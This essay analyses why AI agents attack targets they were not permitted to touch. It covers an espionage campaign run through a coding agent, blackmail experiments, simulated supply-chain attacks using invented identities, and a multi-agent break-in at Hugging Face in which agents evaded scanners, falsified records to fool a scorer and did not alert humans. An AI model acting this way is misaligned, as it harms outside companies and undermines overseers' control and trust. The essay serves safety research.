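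The agents were also worse at deciding where to look. When Wiz Research and Irregular pointed them at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the agents solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from one part of the site to another, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

The researchers then gave an agent a real incident to investigate. It took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing. A human investigator found the cause in about five minutes by searching more widely. The comparison was unfair to the agent, because the researchers had given it three starting points, all of them wrong, and the human had watched it fail before trying something else. Still, an experienced person would probably have questioned the starting points long before taking 500 actions.

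Flags can also encourage the wrong kind of persistence. One agent ran out of ideas for attacking its target and began exploring its own sandbox. It found a database that the researchers had left open by mistake and submitted the flag it found there.

Newer tests do not settle whether models have become better at judging what matters, because in most of them the testers still define success in advance. Irregular's attacks target real software with no planted flaws, but each has an objective that the testers can verify. In the Fudan study, agents reported some genuine flaws that weren't on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating content with AI. People had to confirm these reports by hand.

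Reports from practice suggest that the problem persists. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using frontier models to scan public code, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a pilot in which false alarms and doubtful findings overwhelmed security teams when there were no human experts to sort the results. Intertek sells cyber services, so it has an interest in finding that customers still need experts, but its account fits what Wiz Research and Irregular saw.

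An agent that overrates a trivial finding may understand each step it took and still misjudge what the steps achieved. A test scored by capturing a flag can hide this failure completely, because the test's designers have already decided that reaching the flag matters and the agent only has to recognise it. This makes it harder to infer understanding from skill.

### An espionage campaign in which people supplied the judgment

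In real espionage, unlike in a capture-the-flag exercise, no flag confirms that the intruder has stolen something valuable. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. The agent looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

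The model overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work, as a flag does in a test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the invented results on an "absence of understanding". They think the same absence explains the July attack on Hugging Face, where in their view the agents pursued an objective without any representation of what their operators intended.

This explanation does not fit the July attack well, because agents there often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. The invented results could also have other explanations. The model might have misread a tool's output, or its training might have rewarded confident reports of success. The false reports therefore show that the model was unreliable, but we can't tell from them what it understood.

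Observers also differ over how autonomous the campaign was. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. The independent analysts they cite were less impressed, pointing out that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the novelty was in their coordination and the volume of work. They thought the need for human checking still prevented full autonomy.

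Much of this disagreement is about whether to measure autonomy by work or by decisions. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the AI's share of the tactical work, and by that measure GTG-1002 was largely autonomous. But people decided what the work was for and whether its results were real, and those decisions are the ones that bear on judgment. The campaign therefore shows that an AI agent can carry out most of a multi-step intrusion while people supply a good deal of the judgment.

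It is also a poor example of an AI system ignoring whether its actions are legitimate. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. If it believed them, it wrongly thought it had permission. A more suspicious agent might have asked why a security tester needed to sort a client's stolen data. But the operators' lie suggests that they expected the model to cooperate less if it knew the truth.

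The operators' own judgment about detection was not especially good. They ran a secret campaign on a commercial agent, and the company that made the agent caught them.

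## Experiments that could tell ignorance from indifference

Tests of attack skill cannot show why a system attacks somebody it should leave alone, because an agent that doesn't know it is doing harm may type the same commands as one that doesn't care. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing one thing the agent knows or stands to lose and seeing whether it still attacks. Some of the obvious changes would stop both agents, so researchers should first work out what each explanation predicts.

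### A model of the decision to attack

Suppose an agent could finish its task by attacking an outside company. If declining is worth 0 to the agent, the value of attacking is:

V = pR − (1 − s)wH − dC

- p is the chance that the attack helps with the task, and R is the reward for completing it.
- s is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the target is simulated.
- H is the harm and breach of permission that the agent foresees if the target is real.
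- w is the weight it gives to H, from 0 (none) to 1 (full weight).
- d is the chance of detection as the agent sees it, and C is what detection would cost it.

The agent attacks if V is above 0. The formula is only a way to list the considerations that would change a language model's behaviour, and the model need not actually calculate V.

Take an agent that knows its target is real, with p = 0.3, R = 10, s = 0, w = 1, H = 20, d = 0.5 and C = 4. Attacking is worth 3 − 20 − 2 = −19, so it declines. Each of the three explanations of a reckless intrusion changes one of these numbers enough to make attacking worthwhile:

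| Explanation | Value of attacking | After proof that the target is real | After someone spells out the harm | If detection costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken setting (s = 0.99) | 0.8 | −19 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Unforeseen effects (H = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −19 | −1.5 |
| Recognition without restraint (w = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An agent may attack because it thinks the target is simulated, because it has overlooked the harm, or because it gives harm no weight. Proving that the target is real stops only the first agent, and spelling out the harm stops only the second. The third continues in both cases. Raising the penalty for being detected stops all three, so it can't distinguish them. If a company adds monitoring and its agents stop attacking outsiders, it still doesn't know whether they were ignorant or indifferent.

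An agent may also have two faults at once. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the target is simulated, and expects that attacking even a real target would do almost no harm. Attacking is still worth 0.5 to it if researchers only prove that the target is real, and 0.8 if they only spell out the harm. It continues in either test, as an indifferent agent would, and stops only if researchers both prove that the target is real and spell out the harm.

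The weight given to harm, w, can be small without being zero. With these numbers, an agent that gives harm full weight stops once it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the target is real. If w is 0.05, the value of attacking equals s, so the agent continues until it is certain that the target is real. An agent that stops only when the evidence is overwhelming may therefore still care a little about harm.

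Proof that the target is real could also stop an agent for a reason unrelated to harm. An agent looking for the flag in an exercise may conclude that a real company's server won't have it. That reduces p to 0, so attacking is worth −2 even to an agent that doesn't care about harm. In a good test, the attack has to remain useful after the agent learns that the target is real.

### Beliefs about being in a test

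In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models handled a fictional company's email. In one, a model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which gave it the means to blackmail him. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4 sometimes did harmful things of this kind even after acknowledging that they were unethical. In those cases, the model seems to have recognized that the actions were wrong and taken them anyway.

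Anthropic also sorted Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. If the model had done it because it thought nobody could get hurt, it should have done it more often when it said it was in a test.

But Anthropic did not choose which runs would contain which belief, so whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made it behave better. "This is a test" also combines two beliefs. If the model thinks the executive doesn't exist, blackmail seems harmless (a high s in the formula). If it thinks somebody is grading its ethics, blackmail seems likely to get it into trouble (a high d or C). An email account containing both a shutdown plan and an affair is a rather obvious test of ethics, so the second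 belief probably had more influence. In a hacking exercise, though, a model might expect the graders to reward an attack.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) varied the circumstances more systematically than earlier studies, testing models in scenarios that differed in the motivation for the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy. These changes mostly affect what a model stands to gain or how freely it can act, so they are better for finding bad behaviour than for telling ignorance from indifference. Souly also lists models' awareness of being evaluated as a limitation.

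Other researchers have tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by changing its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) mainly when it was being evaluated. When they then added a fixed pattern to its activations, the model went back to writing code as it would for ordinary users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test sometimes made it behave worse.

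This method is very useful because it changes something like the model's belief without changing the evidence. But it would have to be more selective to explain an intrusion. Suppressing a general sense of being tested might lower both the model's confidence that the target is fake and its expectation of being graded, and these two changes push its behaviour in opposite directions.

### Editing the evidence in front of the model

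Anthropic ran experiments closer to the tests in the table after several of its models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. In the experiments, Anthropic edited the evidence at chosen points in the transcripts and reran the models from there, a method called resampling.

Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that it wasn't, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

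This pattern fits an agent with a very small w. An agent that was mistaken about the setting but gave harm full weight would have stopped once there was a serious chance that the target was real, and a completely indifferent agent would have continued regardless. Several times, when Mythos 5 came across signs that the internet was real, it remarked that its next step would succeed either way, which suggests that it was paying more attention to p than to s.

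The result could have other explanations. Unambiguous proof may have led the model to conclude that the attack could no longer win the exercise. The model had also stated many times earlier in the transcript that everything was simulated, and language models tend to produce text consistent with what came before.

Another Anthropic experiment addresses part of that second worry. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history of the attack. These copies were much more likely to classify the outputs as coming from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it did so. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

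Biased reasoning falls somewhere between ignorance and indifference. A man who buys a nearly new bicycle from a stranger for £20 may sincerely say that he didn't know it was stolen, but he could easily have worked it out, and he didn't because he wanted the bicycle. In the formula, s should depend only on the evidence, but his also depends on R. Researchers could test for this bias by keeping the evidence the same and changing the reward. A model's mistake isn't innocent if the model becomes more confident that its target is simulated when it has more to gain from attacking.

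Resampling gave a very different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. It already believed the target was real, so proof of that could not have had this effect. Its main error seems to have been about permission, and it gave permission enough weight that correcting the error often stopped it.

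Anthropic also rebuilt elements of the incidents as simulations to test newer models. In a capture-the-flag exercise based on them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated.

They were right about that, which makes the 30 per cent hard to interpret. An agent that correctly believes nobody can get hurt isn't showing indifference to harm, but it may still be ignoring an instruction, because a rule about scope also applies in an exercise. The formula misses this because it discounts all of H when the target is simulated. A stricter version would apply (1 − s) only to the harm and count the broken instruction in full.

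### Simulated attacks on software developers

In a simulation reported in September 2026, AISI tested whether models would break such a rule by carrying out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, although the software was outside the scope of its security test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

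Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, and the model proposed attacking somebody outside the test. It picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code under. It won the reviewer's trust with harmless contributions and had its other identities post supportive comments. In the simulation, the reviewer accepted the malicious code.

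Astra must have expected somebody to read what its invented supporters wrote. It also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, so it anticipated detection well enough to work against it, at least while detection threatened the attack.

It is harder to tell whether Astra recognised that the attack was illegitimate. AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't explain every case. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its actions by saying that the attack was not dangerous or not forbidden. It may have said this because it didn't foresee the effects or misunderstood what was permitted, but biased reasoning could also have led it to say the same things.

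Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. These requests are the best clue to whether it was ignorant or indifferent, because they suggest it knew it needed permission. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Astra thus seems to have recognised the question of permission more often than Sol did, and it also attacked more often. If ignorance of the rules were the main cause of such attacks, we would expect Astra to have attacked less often. But AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra may have noticed signs that the developers weren't real, and if it believed nobody could get hurt, it might have accepted a doubtful permission as good enough.

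Astra was also more skilled than Sol, which makes the percentages hard to compare. AISI later tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with automated protection against malicious programs and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra gained control in every completed run and that Sol failed every time. If both models had attempted the supply-chain attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra had nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded about one time in five, the results would have looked almost the same as AISI's, even though the models were equally restrained.

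This is probably not the full explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate overall. But skill can also affect whether an agent attempts an attack, even when concern for harm stays the same. Suppose two agents both know their target is real and both give harm a weight of 0.1. With the other numbers as before, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of success values the attack at −1 and declines, while an agent with a 60 per cent chance values it at 2 and attacks.

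Chance is a less likely explanation. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large.

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. In the test OpenAI built after the July attack, Sol often went beyond its scope and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and found it less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation that raised 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra triggered more flags for searching for credentials.

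Both sets of results may be right. Astra could overstep less often in an office and more often in a long hacking task where the permitted routes have failed. If so, no single value of w describes the model, and a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its simulation, so it was testing where trouble was most likely.

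### Retraining and skill

If restraint is separate from skill, it should be possible to retrain a model to be more restrained but just as capable. Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that the two can vary separately. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the scores. They also tested the models in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without a monitor catching it.

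The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed, though with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Capability alone could not explain the differences in failure rates. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. Training models on examples aimed at their misaligned motives lowered the risk while preserving general performance.

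One finding suggests that skill and restraint are harder to separate in practice. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reasoned before answering were more capable than those that didn't, but also had more misaligned motives. A model that reasons longer may find more ways to justify what it tends to do.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the retraining. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and checked the scores. For each kind of behaviour, the leading method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up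 to 4.7 times as large.

The gains were often partial. In two runs on sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. But the same approach also worked on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained it with about 2,400 examples and brought its score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version that Anthropic released. In that experiment, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was in a test, because the model might then have learned to behave well only when watched.

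Chen and colleagues checked whether their methods harmed the models' general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the confidence interval for a score lay entirely below the original model's, so a method could pass despite a modest loss. None of the three tests involves hacking, and none of the ten behaviours is an intrusion, so the results do not show that a model can learn restraint and remain equally good at attacking. They acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning, which may be what makes agents so persistent.

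Even if retraining succeeded completely, it would not show what had changed inside the model. Retraining might raise w, teach the model to notice harm it used to overlook, or teach it to refuse anything that looks like hacking. Refusing everything that looks like hacking would reduce harmful intrusions without making the model any better at recognizing harm.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of the training. If that result holds in real tasks, some of the improvement in its newer models may come from less biased reasoning about evidence rather than greater concern about harm.

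Chen and colleagues' study, without planning to, produced an example of agents recognising a rule but not being restrained by it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its method. One agent planned to use training data that closely copied a test, and wrote that it could defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". That agent recognised the rule and expected its method to be checked, but looked for a way around both the rule and the check.

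### Moral performance and moral competence

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have drawn a related distinction in *Nature* between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that refuses to attack a hospital because its training punished requests containing the word "hospital" performs well on those requests but fails when the word is "clinic" instead.

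According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, the team thinks current tests fall short of proving moral competence. The team also argues that such proof would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale. That seems right, because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. If researchers know which considerations a model responds to, they can predict what it will do in situations they never tested.

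A test of competence would change a morally relevant fact, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. It would also change irrelevant facts, which should make no difference. Anthropic's resampling does something close to this. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about authorisation, as a competent agent would. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, although this had no bearing on how much harm it had done.

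Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, share the concern that existing evaluations may not properly assess moral reasoning. Kilov, Lazar and others show one reason in an experiment in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). On the usual short stories about ethical problems, which make the relevant facts obvious, language models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers hid those facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

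Spelling out a harm for an agent is different from leaving the agent to notice it. A model can know that deleting a company's backups is wrong and still miss that a cleanup command will delete them. In a long intrusion, the important fact may be one line in millions of words of computer output. Even sincere answers in an interview are therefore poor evidence about H.

They may also be poor evidence about w, because a model, like the patient EVR, may give sound advice and not follow it. A test of moral competence that bears on intrusions therefore has to look at what the model does.

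### The experiment still needed

Anthropic varied the evidence about the setting and about authorisation, but reported the clearest effect of each in a different model. AISI clarified the scope but compared models of unequal skill. Chen and colleagues compared models before and after retraining but did not measure hacking. The most informative experiment would vary the evidence and clarify the scope for a single model, and measure its hacking before and after retraining.

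Researchers would first give the model permission to attack a network and measure how often it succeeded. They would then give it four versions of a task in which the same attack would help but was not permitted. The evidence that the target was real would be either ambiguous or conclusive, and the harm and lack of permission would be either stated or left for the model to notice. A model that attacked only when the evidence was ambiguous would have mistaken the setting, and one that attacked only when the harm and lack of permission were unstated would have overlooked them. A model that stopped only when the evidence was conclusive and the harm and lack of permission were stated would have made both mistakes. A model that attacked in all four versions would be indifferent.

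Researchers could change the reward to test whether the model's beliefs about the setting depend on it. They could then retrain the model and repeat the experiments, including the authorised attack. If the model attacked without permission less often but succeeded as often with permission, this would show that restraint can improve while skill stays the same.

Conclusive evidence would be the hardest to get. If the target is a simulation, researchers have to deceive the model into treating it as real, and a capable model may detect the deception. They could instead use a real company's systems with the owners' consent and not mention the consent to the model. But the network would have to be very well isolated, because an agent that would attack one company without permission may well attack another.

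The cost would be manageable. Distinguishing an attack rate of 30 per cent from one of 15 per cent takes about 120 runs of each of the four versions, or 480 in all. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the 480 runs would cost about $80,000.

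## What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote while doing it

Nobody can run such an experiment on the model that carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. But the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The transcripts are strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing things they weren't allowed to do, but weaker evidence of why they continued.

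### From a request for help to a break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym test, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible. The rest of the program never used the output of the flawed code, so exploiting the flaw could not reveal the flag. The agent had noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store, and it left a request for help where they would see it.

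Other agents soon found the request and replied. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90 per cent took part. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons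 that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to use the board. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's developers give a higher estimate, that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the permitted way. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got the correct answer another way.

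### An attack with little to gain

The agents could have passed without breaking into Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any check on how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the permitted vulnerability. They had also read in their instructions that other approaches would fail. An agent could not easily test this belief, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. The belief was false but reasonable, so it counts only slightly against the agents' intelligence.

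Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the stated motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The agents had between three and four motives each on average.

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's code, information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at such tasks | 89 |
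| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning how the scorer worked was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) calls the attack an elaborate cover-up and quotes METR and Redwood Research as saying the agents mainly wanted "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". OpenAI says more simply that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

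The two accounts overlap, and Wijk and colleagues admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But their account fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags, so they had little reason to break in for them but might have wanted to learn how cheating was detected.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and became an important organiser. It knew another agent had searched one set of records and found nothing, but wrote, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." Another organiser hoped Hugging Face hosted the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It recognised this was unlikely but sent other agents to look, and seems to have lost interest when they found nothing.

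These were poor reasons to break into a company, but it made sense for the agents to try things that were unlikely to work when they had almost nothing to lose. They could be much more careful when failure would hurt them. One considered tampering with the scorer as an extra way to pass, but gave up the idea because it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of ruining its own attempt might be over 20 per cent. If the agents had weighed the company's losses in the same way, they would have had a strong reason not to attack Hugging Face, but they rarely considered those losses in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published.

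Some agents did foresee the harm, including the one that decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another described something it had found as evidence of a "massive real HF security breach". Remarks like this also make it less likely that the agents thought Hugging Face was a simulation. But they do not show how many of the 700 considered the harm, because an agent that wrote only about the scorer might have overlooked the harm or might have noticed it without mentioning it.

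The agents were not always good at predicting effects on themselves either. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent decided from very few cases that the restarts followed a schedule. It told others to prepare for the next one, which did not come when predicted. Another agent, urged on by a colleague, tried to cause a restart deliberately and never came back. The others then warned against repeating the experiment. Like Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, the agents learned a good deal by trying things and seeing what happened, but they could also learn from what happened to one another.

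### Rules the agents recognised

One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." That sentence is correct about both the limit and who was entitled to set it. The agent that called the attack out of scope and then wrote "We should continue" gave two reasons: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Neither reason shows that anybody had permitted the attack. If the permitted route cannot work, that is a reason to tell whoever set the task. Peers' behavior can be some evidence of what the rules allow, as when a new employee sees everyone leave at four on Fridays. But these peers were nearly all copies of one model, working on similar tasks and reading the same board. If one of them misjudged what was allowed, the others probably would too, so the agreement of hundreds of agents was little better evidence than one agent's own opinion.

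According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions backed up the limit with a warning that other approaches would fail. This may have made it easier for the agents to treat the limit as an obstacle. An agent can read such an instruction as a limit on what it may do, or as information about how the scorer works. The agents put most of their effort into fooling the scorer, which suggests that they acted on the second reading even when they had written down the first. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot judge how plainly it ruled out attacks on other companies.

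A few agents held back. One stayed out altogether after working out that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face. Another did not damage the machines but still used stolen credentials, so it avoided only the most destructive acts.

The oddest case of restraint was an email to a dataset's owner that the other agents refused to approve. The agent that proposed it wanted to write from a computing environment the agents had hacked and politely ask for access, but worried that emailing a "real researcher" might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access or information. Another agent objected that this would be unwanted contact with somebody outside the exercise, and seems to have advised getting the data from Hugging Face directly. Judging by its name, this second agent was the one that had found the exposed credentials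 and the way into Hugging Face's servers.

The objection was sensible, since the message would have come from a hacked account. But the researcher could have refused the request, while Hugging Face had no say in the break-in. An agent that weighed harm and permission consistently would have objected more strongly to the break-in. This one seems to have objected to social engineering only because it recognised it as a forbidden type of act. That is what one would expect if training had taught the model to avoid certain types of act without teaching it what is wrong with them, though one case is not enough to establish this.

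The agents often took each other's permission seriously. They claimed ownership of shared files, put work on hold at each other's request and vetoed plans. One agent wanted to restore a missing file belonging to an agent that had gone quiet. It asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It then looked at what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. Other agents waited less time, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that the board had not put a hold on using them, and concluded, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, that it was free to find out what the credentials gave access to.

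It is therefore hard to argue that the model had no grasp of permission. Its agents could ask who owned something and who might object, and sometimes they waited for an answer. But they mostly deferred to other agents, which had no right to decide, rather than to OpenAI or Hugging Face. Some may have been mistaken about who was entitled to decide, but those that wrote that the user had not authorised the attack recognised that they lacked permission and carried on anyway.

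Very few agents thought of telling a human. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search all the transcripts for agents that considered it. It found ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents told a human. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents that had reached the internet by several routes did not look for a way to report what they had seen. One agent called for urgent containment after finding a private key, but it posted this on the message board, where only other agents would read it.

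### Detection by machines and by people

The agents wrote frequently about getting past automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. In the examples Wijk and colleagues saw, this reasoning was short-sighted. When a scanner rejected an agent's file or a service blocked its connection, the agent would look for a way around the obstacle to take its next step. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

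The agents rarely considered people when reasoning about detection. A few gave malicious contributions harmless-sounding descriptions, presumably in case somebody at Hugging Face read them. One considered keeping a method off the board for a while to "avoid swarm and service patch", which suggests it expected heavy use by other agents to lead someone to fix the flaw. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

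Hundreds of agents attacked a well-known company and barely considered that its staff would notice. This looks less like a serious failure of foresight given how little human attention had hindered such agents before. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated similar activity during another run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to the July attack came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. For an agent trying only to pass its test, a scanner that could block it immediately was a greater threat than an investigation the following week.

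However, many agents also cared about what happened after their own runs ended. One that was running out of time handed its notes to a successor. Others risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the group, including one that still had a very large budget and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." For agents that wanted to help the group, getting all of it caught would be a real loss. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents that were still working, and later that month OpenAI shut down the model. Ignoring the people who could do this was poor judgment even by the agents' own standards, and indifference to ethics does not explain it, because the failure was one of prediction.

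### How far to trust the record

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they found unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When it summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository, it did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

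Relying on Sol's account was also awkward because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had deceived them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. If Sol's account favoured the agents, it probably made them look more scrupulous and less deceptive than they were, which is a reason to be careful about the stories of restraint. This matters less for the admissions that the attack was out of scope, because Wijk and colleagues quote some of them word for word.

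It is less certain how common the admissions were. Wijk and colleagues checked a random sample of 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task. If one agent in ten had decided this, a sample of 30 would miss all such agents about 4 per cent of the time, and a sample of 10 about 35 per cent of the time. The check therefore does not rule out that a few dozen of the 700 attackers honestly believed the attack was part of their task.

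The finding about alerting humans is more reliable, because the search covered every transcript. It may still have missed some cases, as the search for falsified records did, but even if it found only one in ten, at most about 60 agents out of 1,300 considered telling anyone, which is less than 5 per cent. The table of motives is probably the least reliable of these results, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully and the table covers only agents that joined in a single hour.

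OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication, though Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators, and they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's technical report drew partly on their investigation, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

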